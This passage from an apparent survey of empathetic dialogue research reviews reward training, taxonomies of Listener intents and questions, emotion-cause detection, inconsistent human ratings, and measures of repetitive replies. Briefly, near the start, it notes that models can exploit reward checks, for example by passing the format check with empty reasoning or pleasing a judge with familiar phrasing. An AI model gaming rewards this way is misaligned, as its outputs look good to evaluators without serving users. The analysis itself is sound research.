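If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The advantages depend only on differences within the group, so a story that is easy to answer well doesn't raise them.

Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade the replies. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

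| | Correct label | Empathy | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 2.59 | 3.75 |
| Fine-tuned on KardiaBench | 66.4% | 3.74 | 4.39 |
| Then trained with the three-part reward | 66.5% | 3.79 | 4.64 |
| Then trained with a learned preference reward | 44.9% | 3.10 | 4.12 |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of Kardia-R1's gain in empathy. The three-part reward adds 0.05, and a reward model trained on preferences makes the replies considerably worse. Three psychology experts preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o, but they did not compare it with the version trained only by fine-tuning.

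A model can exploit each part of the reward. It can pass the format check with four correctly marked sections even if the reasoning is empty, and it can give the correct label without being kind. A judge model may also give high marks for polished phrases that it would have written itself.

Most of the newer work has moved away from EmpatheticDialogues to longer conversations with simulated users, and several of these systems return to the idea behind look-ahead. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user react to each sampled reply and scores the reaction +1, 0 or −1. In *EmoLLM* (2026), one reward is the net improvement in the user's predicted emotional state over a whole conversation, which is at least a longer view than one message. *MICA* (2026) tracks three scores for what the user still needs and rewards the reduction in their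 distance d from zero:

reward = d(before the reply) − d(after the reply)

If the scores go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 2, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3.6 and the reward is 1.4. Basing the reward on the final distance alone would penalise a good reply to someone who started in a terrible state.

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering Curry and Cercas Curry's objection. Its reward depends on how well the supporter understands and responds, how the other person receives the response, and how the exchange looks to a bystander, so improving that person's mood is not enough on its own. Participants in a blinded study preferred the PERM model 70% of the time.

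*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training carries over. It compared several systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, including RLVER, whose reward comes from a simulated user's emotions. The paper's own system writes new criteria at every turn, giving more weight to comfort at one point and to practical next steps at another. Each cell below gives the scores from three judges: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.5.

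| | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 / 8 / 32 | 43 / 43 / 32 | 15 / 16 / 23 |
| Kardia-R1 | 25 / 27 / 64 | 29 / 24 / 24 | 11 / 13 / 12 |
| RLVER | 47 / 53 / 65 | 44 / 44 / 32 | 26 / 15 / 19 |
| Huang and colleagues | 91 / 99 / 97 | 56 / 60 / 38 | 96 / 84 / 38 |

RLVER made its large gains on SentientBench, which uses the same kind of simulated user that supplied RLVER's training reward. On EQBench3 it did no better than the model it started from, and on EMPA two of the three judges scored it lower than that model. Kardia-R1 scored below its starting model on both tests under every judge, though it was trained with user profiles that other tests may not supply.

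Huang and colleagues' system improved in every evaluation, but by very different amounts. On EMPA, it gained 80 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 15 when scored by GPT-5.5. Its training reward came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is in the same model family as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

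## Annotating what Listeners do and what caused the emotion

EmpRL had to learn from Reddit what an empathetic reply looks like, because EmpatheticDialogues labels the Speaker's emotion but not what the Listener did. It also doesn't label which part of a story caused the emotion. Other researchers have since annotated both.

### What Listeners do

For *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, Welivita and Pu sampled 20 conversations for each of eight emotion labels. An expert labelled the purpose, or intent, of each of the 521 sentences the Listeners wrote. Labelling sentences instead of whole replies makes sense because many replies have two purposes. For example, "Those symptoms are scary! Do you think it's Corona?" acknowledges the Speaker's worry and then asks a question. Welivita and Pu then grouped similar purposes into 15 intents.

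| Intent | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 24.4% | "What are you looking forward to?" |
| Acknowledging | 22.5% | "That sounds like double good news." |
| Agreeing | 9.6% | "That's a great feeling, I agree!" |
| Consoling | 7.9% | "I hope he gets the help he needs." |
| Encouraging | 5.4% | "Hopefully you will catch those great deals!" |
| Sympathizing | 5.4% | "So sorry to hear that." |
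| Wishing | 4.4% | "Hey congratulations to you!" |
| Suggesting | 4.0% | "Maybe you two should go to the pet store" |
| Sharing own thoughts | 4.0% | "I would love to have a boy too" |
| Sharing own experience | 3.8% | "I had a friend who went through the same thing." |
| Advising | 2.7% | "Don't take too much money with you." |
| Expressing care or concern | 2.3% | "I hope the surgery went successfully" |
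| Expressing relief | 1.5% | "I am glad you were okay." |
| Disapproving | 1.2% | "But America is so great now!" |
| Appreciating | 1.0% | "You are very trusting." |

The rarest intents are based on five or six sentences each. Some intents also depend on context. For example, "I hope they find a vaccine soon" counts as encouraging after good news and consoling after bad news.

To label the whole dataset, Welivita and Pu kept the eight most common intents and merged the other seven, including expressing care and sharing a similar experience, into "neutral". They then searched the remaining conversations for typical phrases, such as "me too" for agreeing and "sorry to hear" for sympathizing. This produced about 7,000 labelled examples, according to *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, so over nine in ten came from the search.

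A RoBERTa classifier trained on these examples and on the situation descriptions chose the correct one of 41 labels (32 emotions and nine intents) 65.9% of the time. It is probably less accurate on ordinary replies, which may not contain the phrases used in the search. It also classifies each text without its context, so it can't reliably separate encouraging from consoling, and the search used "I hope … will" for both.

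In the classifier's labels, questioning and acknowledging follow every kind of emotion. Sympathizing and consoling mostly follow unhappy stories, while encouraging and wishing follow happy ones. Listeners seldom expressed an emotion of their own. After a sad or angry opening, they were much more likely to ask a question than to express a similar or opposite emotion, which does not fit well with systems designed to mirror the Speaker's emotion. One Listener asked a surprised Speaker whether it was a happy shock or a bad one, which is a sensible way to handle "surprised", the label that MIME gets wrong.

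The Listener's first reply is usually a question or an acknowledgement, with sympathy for stronger feelings such as "devastated". Agreement and suggestions are more common in the second reply. Second replies are also more emotional, and Welivita and Pu suggest that some Listeners may be confusing the Speaker's distress with their own. But their example, a Listener who hears about a rotten cheeseburger and writes, "Oh gross, makes me never want McDonalds again," looks more like solidarity than distress.

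### Why so many questions?

Svikhnushina, Voinea and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Questions in Social Dialogs*, counted 20,201 Listener questions and found at least one in 61.4% of conversations. The dataset has about 51,000 Listener replies, so there are roughly two questions for every five replies. The rate is almost the same in the hand-labelled sample, which has 127 questions in an estimated 330 replies.

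The collection procedure probably explains part of this. Listeners knew only what the Speaker had told them, and each pair had to write at least four utterances, so a question was an easy way to learn more and keep the chat going. People labelled 3,940 questions in the Listener's first reply and 1,274 in the second. The second reply usually ended the conversation, so a question there would have gone unanswered.

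Svikhnushina and colleagues gave each question two labels, one for what the Listener is asking (the act) and one for what the question is meant to do for the Speaker (the intent). When a Speaker's cat had vomited on their shoes, the Listener asked, "Is your cat ill?" The act is suggesting a reason, and the intent is sympathizing. They developed the labels on about 310 questions, then had three Mechanical Turk workers label each question in a larger sample and kept a label if at least two workers chose it.

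About 52% of the questions request information, 19% ask about consequences ("Did they steal a lot?") and 11% ask about causes ("What happened?"). The rest mostly suggest a solution, suggest a reason or check that the Listener has understood. About 3% are rhetorical or ironic, such as one Listener's "only ten?" in reply to a Speaker who had eaten ten Big Macs.

| Intent of the question | Share | Speaker's news | Listener's question |
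|---|---|---|---|
| Express interest | 55.3% | Applied for a better-paid position | "what is the position?" |
| Express concern | 20.3% | Cries when thinking of a sister | "what happened to her!?" |
| Sympathize | 7.1% | Girlfriend cheated | "How did you find out?" |
| Amplify excitement | 4.5% | Holiday in Florida | "To the beach?" |
| Offer relief | 3.3% | Bakery stopped making donuts | "Can you get donuts somewhere else?" |
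| Support | 1.9% | Studied hard for a test | "I hope you did well?" |
| Amplify pride | 1.8% | Nephew caught a huge fish | "did you teach him how to fish?" |
| Amplify joy | 1.7% | Qualified as a teacher | "Do you already have a job lined up?" |
| De-escalate | 1.6% | Neighbour won't clear up rubbish | "Have you tried to talk to them about it?" |
| Pass judgement | 1.2% | Hopes for free government courses | "Government?" |
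| Moralize | 0.9% | Blamed a child for a broken remote | "Did you apologize to him?" |
| Motivate | 0.5% | Boring weekend | "why not make it exciting yourself?" |

The most common combination, a request for information that expresses interest, accounts for 39% of the questions. Much of the listening in EmpatheticDialogues is therefore friendly curiosity. Such curiosity can be empathetic, especially when the Listener needs to know more before saying anything useful, but it doesn't require much understanding of the Speaker's feelings.

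The intent labels are also uncertain. At least two of the three workers agreed on the act for 83.6% of questions and on the intent for 75.8%. Because a few labels are so common, workers who chose labels at random in the final proportions would reach about 68% for acts and 71% for intents. These baselines are probably a little high, since majority voting favours common labels, but agreement on intent was clearly weak. The final intent labels matched the lead researcher's own for 68% of a sample of 450 questions.

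Svikhnushina and colleagues report that almost half of the Speakers' negative emotions eased after a question, while two thirds of positive emotions persisted. They take this as evidence that the questions are effective, but don't compare them with replies that contain no question. An answer may also sound neutral just because it is factual. The cat's owner replied that the cat "just ate too much", which counts as a move from negative to neutral, though the question may not have comforted the owner.

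Lahnala and colleagues counted the response intents and the question intents among the most direct empathy labels in their study, but classed question acts as only adjacent to empathy.

### EmpHi: choosing an intent before writing

The intent labels let researchers compare models' replies with those of human Listeners. *EmpHi* (Chen, Li and Yang, 2022) trained a BERT classifier on the nine categories, reaching 87.75% accuracy, and applied it to replies from earlier systems. When the Speaker was sad, MIME mostly produced sympathetic replies like "I am sorry to hear that", while human Listeners also asked questions, acknowledged and agreed.

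They measured the difference with KL divergence. If humans use intent k with frequency pₖ and a model uses it with frequency qₖ, then

KL = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the model's frequencies match the humans'. Suppose humans ask questions half the time and sympathize half the time, while a model asks questions 5% of the time and sympathizes 95%. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.95) = 0.83.

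EmpHi corrects this bias by choosing an intent before it writes. It reads the conversation with a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time, and predicts a probability for each intent. It then samples an intent from those probabilities. In training, the decoder instead receives the classifier's label for the human reply and learns a vector for each intent. At each word, a gate controls how much of the intent's vector the decoder uses.

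EmpHi also has 30 keywords for each intent, such as "understand" and "exactly" for agreeing, and can copy them into the reply much as KEMP copies words from its graph.

Five volunteers rated the replies in 100 dialogues, and four annotators made the direct comparisons.

| | KL from human intents | Empathy | Relevance | EmpHi wins / loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask Transformer | 4.570 | 2.68 | 2.58 | 56.5% / 21.5% |
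| MIME | 1.949 | 2.89 | 2.90 | 53.0% / 27.0% |
| MoEL | 1.545 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 45.0% / 28.5% |
| EmpHi | 0.025 | 3.48 | 3.66 | – |
| Human Listeners | 0 | 4.04 | 4.40 | – |

EmpHi's leads are too large to be due to chance, and with 11 million parameters it is the smallest of the four models. It is less certain that the intents caused these leads. Removing the intents lowered the combined BLEU score from 0.382 to 0.352, but nobody rated that version for empathy.

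EmpHi's very small KL figure is also less impressive than it looks. EmpHi samples its intents, while the other systems mostly write their most likely reply, which can turn a moderate preference for sympathy into a near-universal one. A program that ignored the Speaker and drew intents in human proportions would also score close to 0.

A better test is whether each reply has the same intent as the human reply. EmpHi's replies matched 26.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% without the intent information. Choosing intents at random, in the proportions found in the hand-labelled sentences, would match about 16% of the time. The improvement is modest, though a perfect score isn't a reasonable goal because several intents may suit the same story.

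Sampling can also lead to unsuitable responses. One Speaker was proud that his wife had got a job at Microsoft without a four-year degree. EmpHi gave sympathizing a probability of 1.4%, so about one time in 70 it would tell him that it was sorry to hear the news. It gave acknowledging 40.9% and questioning 28.6%, which were both sensible choices, but its question was "How long have you been working?", as if the Speaker had got the job.

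*Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* had already introduced a model that chose from all 41 labels before writing a reply. On EmpatheticDialogues, its choice matched the human reply's label 35% of the time. Raters judged 48.9% of its replies good after fine-tuning, and most of those were questions, acknowledgements or agreement. Before fine-tuning, they judged 18.6% good, barely more than the 18.0% for a plain Transformer with the same pretraining. Raters did not evaluate a fine-tuned plain Transformer, so it remains unclear how much the labels helped.

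Later systems combined intents with other signals. *Empathetic Response Generation with State Management* (2022) predicts the Listener's emotion as well as the intent, and *StyEmp* (2024) uses the nine intents alongside the three EPITOME mechanisms.

### Finding the words that state the cause

When a model responds with a question, the question also has to be about the right thing. In an example from *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021), a joyful Speaker says "I got a gift from a friend last vacation!" The model should ask what the gift was rather than ask about the vacation, because the gift caused the joy.

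Kim and colleagues created EmoCause to test whether a model can find such words. They had three workers read each situation description from the validation and test data, along with its emotion label, and mark the words that stated the cause. They discouraged the workers from marking words that merely name a feeling, and kept only the words that all three had chosen. EmoCause covers about 4,600 descriptions, with an average of 2.3 cause words each. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only the person who wrote a description knows the true cause.

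Common cause words include "spider" for afraid and "toilet" for embarrassed. But "interview" is common for both anxious and confident, and "vacation" for both anticipating and disappointed, so a fixed list of words for each emotion would not be enough.

The model that finds the causes is trained without these annotations. Kim and colleagues trained BART to write a situation description from its emotion label, and they compare this task to imagining oneself in the Speaker's place. For a new text c, the model calculates p(c | e), the probability of writing c given each emotion e. Because the labels are almost equally common, Bayes' rule reduces to choosing the emotion with the highest p(c | e).

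The model then scores each word w by how strongly it points to the chosen emotion ê:

score(w) = p(w | ê, earlier words) / Σ p(w | e′, earlier words)

The sum runs over ê and the two least likely emotions. If ê is "joyful" and "gift" has a probability of 0.02 under it and 0.004 and 0.001 under the other two, the word's score is 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8. A word equally likely under all three, as "last" might be, scores 0.33.

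This table gives the share of the annotated cause words that each method found:

| | One guess | Three guesses | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 10.7% | 30.6% | 48.5% |
| BERT's attention | 13.8% | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 17.3% | 48.1% | 68.4% |
| Human, on 100 examples | 41.3% | 81.1% | 95.0% |

The method performs better than the alternatives but much worse than a person. One likely reason for the gap is that the score measures association, not causation. The word "happy" would score highly in a joyful story, even though it names the emotion rather than its cause.

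### Making the reply attend to the cause

Kim and colleagues use the five highest-scoring words to steer an existing dialogue model without retraining it. They replace these words to create two false contexts, or distractors. For "I was sick from the flu", a distractor might be "I was laughing from the relief". At each step, the method favours words that would help someone tell the real context from the distractors. In simplified form,

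new score(w) = p(w | c) × [ p(w | c) / Σ p(w | c′) ]^α

where the sum runs over the real context c and both distractors. The full version also takes into account the words already written.

For example, suppose the generic word "that" has a probability of 0.30 in all three contexts, while "sick" has 0.05 in the real context and 0.005 in each distractor. With α = 2, "that" scores 0.30 × (1/3)² = 0.033 and "sick" scores 0.05 × (0.833)² = 0.035, so the specific word now ranks slightly higher.

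They tried this on MIME, BlenderBot and DodecaTransformer, a model trained on twelve dialogue tasks. EPITOME classifiers scored the replies from 0 to 2. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then the score with unrelated contexts as distractors, then the score with the cause words replaced.

| | Exploration | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| MIME | 0.12 → 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.10 → 0.13 |
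| DodecaTransformer | 0.25 → 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.23 → 0.30 |
| BlenderBot | 0.28 → 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.26 |

Unrelated distractors produce nearly all of the gain in exploration, so identifying the cause of the emotion adds little. Identifying the cause matters more for interpretation, which improves in DodecaTransformer and BlenderBot only when the distractors target the cause words. Giving those two models a predicted emotion label instead lowered their interpretation scores.

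Human judges compared the steered and original replies to 100 contexts. They found the steered version more empathetic for MIME (46.7% to 20.0%) and DodecaTransformer (42.1% to 28.8%). For BlenderBot, the steered version's lead of 44.6% to 37.4% could be due to chance.

When one Speaker reported that criminals had shot the neighbours and run into the woods, an unsteered model generated "Did you get a chance to talk to them?" and the steered version generated "Did they get caught?" But focusing on the wrong word can make a reply worse. Another Speaker was proud of finishing a marathon that crossed the Grand Canal on a bridge of boats. The method included "Grand" and "Canal" among its cause words, and the reply began "Wow, that sounds amazing!" and continued "I've never been to Europe, but I've heard of it."

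## Do the later systems improve on the first one?

Nearly every system described so far did better than the earlier systems its designers tested it against. But the published ratings can't support a single ranking, with MoEL ahead of the original models, MIME ahead of MoEL, and so on, because the same system often scores very differently from one study to the next.

### One system, several ratings

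The table below gives average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, for MoEL, MIME and the human Listeners. The second row comes from *HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced sentiment look-ahead.

| Study | Raters | MoEL | MIME | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 221 crowd workers | – | – | 4.19 |
| HappyBot | Three crowd workers per reply | – | – | 3.65 |
| MoEL | Three crowd workers per reply | 3.44 | – | 3.93 |
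| MIME | Three annotators | 3.71 | 3.87 | – |
| KEMP | Three professional annotators | 3.37 | 3.38 | – |
| LEMPEx | Three annotators | – | 3.00 | 4.48 |
| EmpHi | Five volunteers | 3.18 | 2.89 | 4.04 |

Comparing ratings from different rows is misleading. MIME's 3.87 is higher than the human Listeners' rating in the HappyBot study, but MIME trailed the human Listeners by nearly a point and a half in the LEMPEx study by Majumder and colleagues, some of whom had also built MIME. KEMP's 3.49 is well below MIME's 3.87, but KEMP scored slightly higher than MIME when Li and colleagues had the same annotators rate both systems, and judges preferred KEMP in a direct comparison by 36.6% to 20.6%. Even the order of MoEL and MIME depends on the study, since EmpHi's raters put MoEL first.

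The studies differ in their raters, samples and questions. Lin and colleagues drew 100 dialogues at random, while Majumder and colleagues took four contexts for each emotion label. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether a reply showed an understanding of the Speaker's feelings, while KEMP's annotators judged whether it expressed the appropriate emotion. The reply "That's great!" has the right emotion for the promotion story but doesn't show much understanding, so it could easily score higher on KEMP's question.

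Some papers gave raters stricter instructions. Raters for *StyEmp* had to give a 3 to a reply that was roughly right but generic, and a 5 only to one that addressed the Speaker's particular feelings or experiences. "I'm sorry to hear that" would get a 3 under these instructions, while a rater answering the original question might well give it a 4. Kim and colleagues used a four-point scale, on which MIME averaged 2.94. Their raters agreed only weakly, scoring 0.26 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

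*Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), a survey, calls for a common scale so that researchers can compare their results. A common scale would help but would not be enough. The score of Rashkin and colleagues' basic retrieval model rose by about half a point between two rounds of rating by the same team. Sabour and colleagues evaluated CEM with direct comparisons instead of ratings because, they argued, people apply different criteria to a five-point scale. Direct comparisons are more trustworthy, but each covers only two systems.

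Several studies rated human replies as well as a system's, but the gap between the two ratings is an unreliable way to compare systems across studies. In the original experiments, the fine-tuned generative model scored 0.94 below the human Listeners. The plain model in the HappyBot study, a recurrent network trained on three small datasets, scored only 0.64 below them. It is hard to believe that the weaker model was closer to human. The gap also varied for the same system, as MoEL scored 0.49 below the human replies in its own study and 0.86 below them in the EmpHi study.

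### Smaller copies of the original

Later studies often included a version of the original system, but usually a much smaller one. The multitask Transformer in Lin and colleagues' study has 17 million parameters. The original generative model was five times as large and had been pretrained on Reddit.

Li and colleagues report a perplexity of 38.30 for their version of EmoPrepend-1, whereas Rashkin and colleagues reported 24.30. KEMP itself, at 36.89, is also far worse than the original. The models may divide up text differently, but a gap this large is to be expected when the pretraining is left out. Shin and colleagues gave the amount of pretraining data as one reason their BLEU scores were lower than the original ones.

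Beating the copy of Rashkin and colleagues' system therefore suggests that MoEL's decoders or KEMP's concepts help a small model that learns mostly from EmpatheticDialogues, but it doesn't show whether MoEL or KEMP is better than the original system.

### Running the systems side by side

Lee and colleagues addressed this by running the systems themselves. They surveyed 21 empathetic dialogue systems and selected those that had public code and were trained on EmpatheticDialogues. They count nine, apparently including the original, since their results cover it and eight later systems: MoEL, MIME, KEMP, CEM, SEEK, CARE, EmpHi and EmoCause. (EmoCause here means Kim and colleagues' method for steering replies toward the cause of an emotion.) They had each system reply to the same 5,255 contexts from the test set and compared the replies with those the human Listeners wrote.

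They did not produce a new overall empathy score. They took four qualities that counselling research connects with empathy and measured each one automatically.

Specificity is how far a reply deals with particular feelings and events instead of generalities. Lee and colleagues estimate it from how rare the words are, using normalised inverse document frequency (NIDF):

IDF(w) = log(R / c_w)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − min IDF) / (max IDF − min IDF)

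R is the number of texts in the dataset, and c_w is the number that contain the word w. If there are 10,000 replies, with the most common word appearing in 5,000 of them and the rarest in one, then "sorry" would have an NIDF of 0.19 if it appeared in 1,000 replies, and "enchiladas" would have an NIDF of 0.81 if it appeared in five. A reply's score is the average NIDF of its words.

All nine systems were less specific than the human Listeners. Most of the later systems scored within 0.005 of the original, and four scored below it. Misspellings may slightly inflate the human lead, because the measure counts rare words as specific. Still, it should have detected any large gain in specificity from commonsense knowledge or emotion labels.

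The reflection level is how well a reply captures what the other person means. To a Speaker who hears noises at night, "You keep hearing noises" would be a simple reflection, and "You don't feel safe in your own home" would be a complex one. Lee and colleagues scored this with PAIR, a version of RoBERTa that one of them had helped develop to give trainee counsellors feedback. Six systems scored below the original, and all but one scored below the human Listeners. The human scores were low too, so imitating these Listeners is a poor way to learn reflection. Lee and colleagues also warn that PAIR may be less accurate on casual chat than on the counselling data it was trained on.

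To measure how closely the words in a reply matched the Speaker's emotionally, they looked up each word's intensity, pleasantness and energy in published lists, including the NRC-VAD list that KEMP uses. They subtracted the highest value in the reply from the highest value in the Speaker's message, so a result near zero means a close match. In many cases MoEL and MIME matched the Speaker better than the newer systems did.

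I would put little weight on that result. Because only the highest value counts, the word "nice" would make a message about the death of a nice neighbour score as very pleasant. The differences can also be positive or negative, so they cancel out in an average. A model that responded gloomily to good news and cheerfully to bad news could average close to zero.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the larger limitation that no human study has confirmed their measures track empathy. They present the measures as a way to find weaknesses in existing systems, and say that a human study would be needed before anyone used them as a benchmark.

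### Folding repeated phrases

The fourth quality is diversity, and it produced the most striking results. Lee and colleagues wanted to detect stock phrases, which distinct-n does only indirectly. Their program looks for phrases of two or more words and gives each a score:

score = (number of words in the phrase) × (number of times it occurs)

It replaces the phrase with the highest score by a single symbol, treats that symbol as a word, and starts again. It stops when no phrase occurs more than once. Lee and colleagues illustrate this "folding" with three replies:

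| Reply | After one fold | After two folds |
|---|---|---|
| I am so sorry to hear that | A to hear that | B that |
| I am so sorry, stay strong | A, stay strong | A, stay strong |
| I am so sorry to hear the news | A to hear the news | B the news |

"I am so sorry" has four words and occurs three times, so it scores 12, while "I am" scores only 6. "I am so sorry to hear" also scores 12, but the example folds the shorter phrase, replacing it with A. The highest-scoring phrase is then "A to hear", which scores 3 × 2 = 6 and becomes B. No phrase repeats after that, so the folding ends with three templates.

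The program then arranges the templates in a tree, where replies that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge. Counting the comma as a word, the three original replies need 12 nodes and the folded ones need 8, so folding shrinks the tree to 67% of its original size. Two of the 8 nodes, or 25%, are folded phrases. When a system relies more on stock phrases, the tree shrinks more and folded phrases make up a larger share of its nodes.

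Folding doesn't change the number of different replies, since each template expands back into exactly one reply. The first column of figures below is therefore the number of different replies each system gave to the 5,255 contexts.

| | Different replies | Share of contexts | Folded phrases in the tree | Different first words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Listeners | 5,201 | 99.0% | 13.1% | 407 |
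| EmoCause | 4,795 | 91.2% | 22.7% | 759 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 89.8% | 26.7% | 17 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 64.4% | 35.3% | 25 |
| Original system | 2,614 | 49.7% | 39.4% | 37 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 36.6% | 46.9% | 21 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 19.2% | 51.3% | 23 |
| MoEL | 984 | 18.7% | 53.7% | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 17.6% | 49.9% | 10 |
| CEM | 795 | 15.1% | 52.1% | 23 |

Five of the eight later systems repeated their replies more than the original did. CEM's training includes a loss that penalizes common words, but CEM still used each reply for between six and seven contexts on average, so its replies can't have been very specific to any of them.

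MoEL also probably often repeated a phrase within a single reply. Folding shrank its tree to 3.9% of its original size, compared with 60% for the human replies and 30% to 43% for the other systems. That implies about 40 nodes for each different reply before folding, compared with 12 for the human replies. In an example from Majumder and colleagues, a Speaker has lost a favourite hoodie and the reply consists of "i am sorry to hear that" three times.

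MIME's high count is somewhat suspect because Sabour and colleagues found the opposite with distinct-2, where MIME scored 1.90 and CEM 2.99. Both results can be true, since ten stock openings and ten stock endings can form 100 different replies that contain few different pairs of words. MIME's replies start with only 17 different words, and the random draw in its emotion mixture lets it vary the combinations. Its replies are also longer, averaging 12.8 words to CEM's 9.6, which leaves more room for them to differ.

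A unique reply can still be a bad one. When a Speaker said their father had phoned in tears asking for help, MIME replied, "That is good to hear. How did he die?"

The comparison with the original may also be unfair to the later systems. If Lee and colleagues ran the released version with its Reddit pretraining, it was trained on far more conversation than MoEL, KEMP or CEM, which could explain its variety. The same could be true of EmoCause, which steers an existing dialogue model. Lee and colleagues don't name the model they used, but Kim and colleagues had tried the method on BlenderBot, which is heavily pretrained. So the counts show that most of these systems are repetitive, but not that the emotion decoders or commonsense modules are the cause.

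The original system's responses began with 37 different words, which also suggests that it was a generative model, since a retrieval model would have reused openings written by people. So the comparison probably left out Rashkin and colleagues' retrieval models, which had received higher empathy ratings than their generative ones.

### Rating one reply at a time

Human raters had seen replies from all of these systems, but the usual ratings didn't show how often the replies recurred. Lee and colleagues explain why with an imaginary chatbot that answers "I'm happy to hear that" if a message sounds positive and "I'm sorry to hear that" if it sounds negative. Suppose one judge sees its reply to a Speaker with a sick cat, and another sees its reply to a Speaker upset about something else. Both judges find "I'm sorry to hear that" empathetic, relevant and fluent, and neither can know that the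 other saw the same sentence.

Lee and colleagues didn't test this chatbot on real raters, and their claim that its replies would always pass is too strong. Under StyEmp's instructions, the replies would get a 3. Raters in the original experiments also scored human replies well above those of the generative models, so they must notice some of what stock phrases lack. But the main point holds for any rating of isolated replies, even by careful raters. Showing each judge ten replies from the same system would expose the two-sentence chatbot immediately.

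Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening would soon recognise the two sentences and have good reason to doubt that it had understood anything. Repetition across conversations does no harm to a Speaker who uses the chatbot only once, because they see only their own conversation.

Lee and colleagues' own test covers only part of this. As usual on this benchmark, each system received the human Listener's earlier replies instead of its own. Lee and colleagues call this piecewise, and admit that a system's replies, put together, would probably not form a coherent conversation. The test reveals repetition across many Speakers, but not whether a system would keep repeating itself to one person.

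Two studies of much larger language models suggest that the objection still matters. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave three language models empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, and gave human writers with a background in psychology 3.71. Yet 83–90% of the models' replies fitted a single template, which restates the problem and validates the feelings before moving on to advice or information. In a separate sample with newer models, 60–83% of replies fitted it. This is a milder kind of repetition than two fixed sentences, because restating the problem requires attention to what the person wrote. Still, a judge who reads only one reply could not notice the pattern.

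Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked at whole conversations, in which each model had to follow its own earlier replies. They tagged every reply with the tactics it used, such as validation, advice or a question, and calculated

stickiness = P(tactic in this reply | same tactic in the previous reply)

The repetition of tactics between consecutive replies was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some of this gap comes from overuse, since the models gave advice in 64–89% of their replies, and a tactic that common will often recur by chance. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, while for people the previous reply made little difference. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, did not detect the repetition, as it rated consecutive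 replies about equally similar for people (0.87) and models (0.86). Users were less willing to talk to a model again when its tactics repeated more, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and they may have been reacting to something else that accompanied the repetition.

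## From chatbot ingredient to test of large language models

MoEL, CEM and their successors were built only to respond to feelings. In 2020, Facebook researchers, including two of the creators of EmpatheticDialogues, trained a general chatbot partly on the dataset. Within a few years, large language models could write sympathetic replies without being trained on it, and researchers began to use its conversations mainly for testing.

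### BlendedSkillTalk: empathy as one of three skills

*Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson et al., 2020) combined EmpatheticDialogues with two other datasets. ConvAI2, an extension of Persona-Chat, trains a model to talk about itself. Wizard of Wikipedia trains it to discuss a topic in depth, using conversations in which one person draws on encyclopedia articles.

A model trained on all three may still fail to switch between them at the right time, so Smith and colleagues also collected BlendedSkillTalk, a set of 6,808 conversations that mix the three skills. The training conversations average 11.2 utterances, more than twice as many as in EmpatheticDialogues. Two workers each received a short persona and continued a conversation from a pair of utterances taken from one of the older datasets. At every turn, one of them saw three suggested replies, one from a model trained on each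 dataset. That worker used a suggestion about a fifth of the time, and 40% of the suggestions used came from the EmpatheticDialogues model.

The experiments used a retrieval model with 256 million parameters, pretrained on Reddit. When trained on the three datasets together, the model unexpectedly learned to treat a persona as a cue to talk about itself, because only the ConvAI2 conversations came with one. In BlendedSkillTalk, where everyone has a persona, it took 64% of its replies from ConvAI2 and 24% from EmpatheticDialogues. Adding a persona and a topic to every training conversation changed these shares to 39% and 32%.

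Workers then chatted with the models and rated their own conversations, at least 100 per model. The empathy question asked whether the replies showed an understanding of "your feelings", meaning the worker's own.

| Fine-tuned on | P@1,100 on EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 42.6% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 47.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 65.1% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
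| BlendedSkillTalk | 52.0% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| The three older datasets | 63.2% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| The three, then BlendedSkillTalk | – | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Each rating has a margin of error of 0.2 or 0.3, so two models' ratings have to differ by 0.3 to 0.4 for the gap to be reliable. The last model's half-point lead over the EmpatheticDialogues specialist is large enough, but the specialist's 0.2-point lead over the ConvAI2 model is too small.

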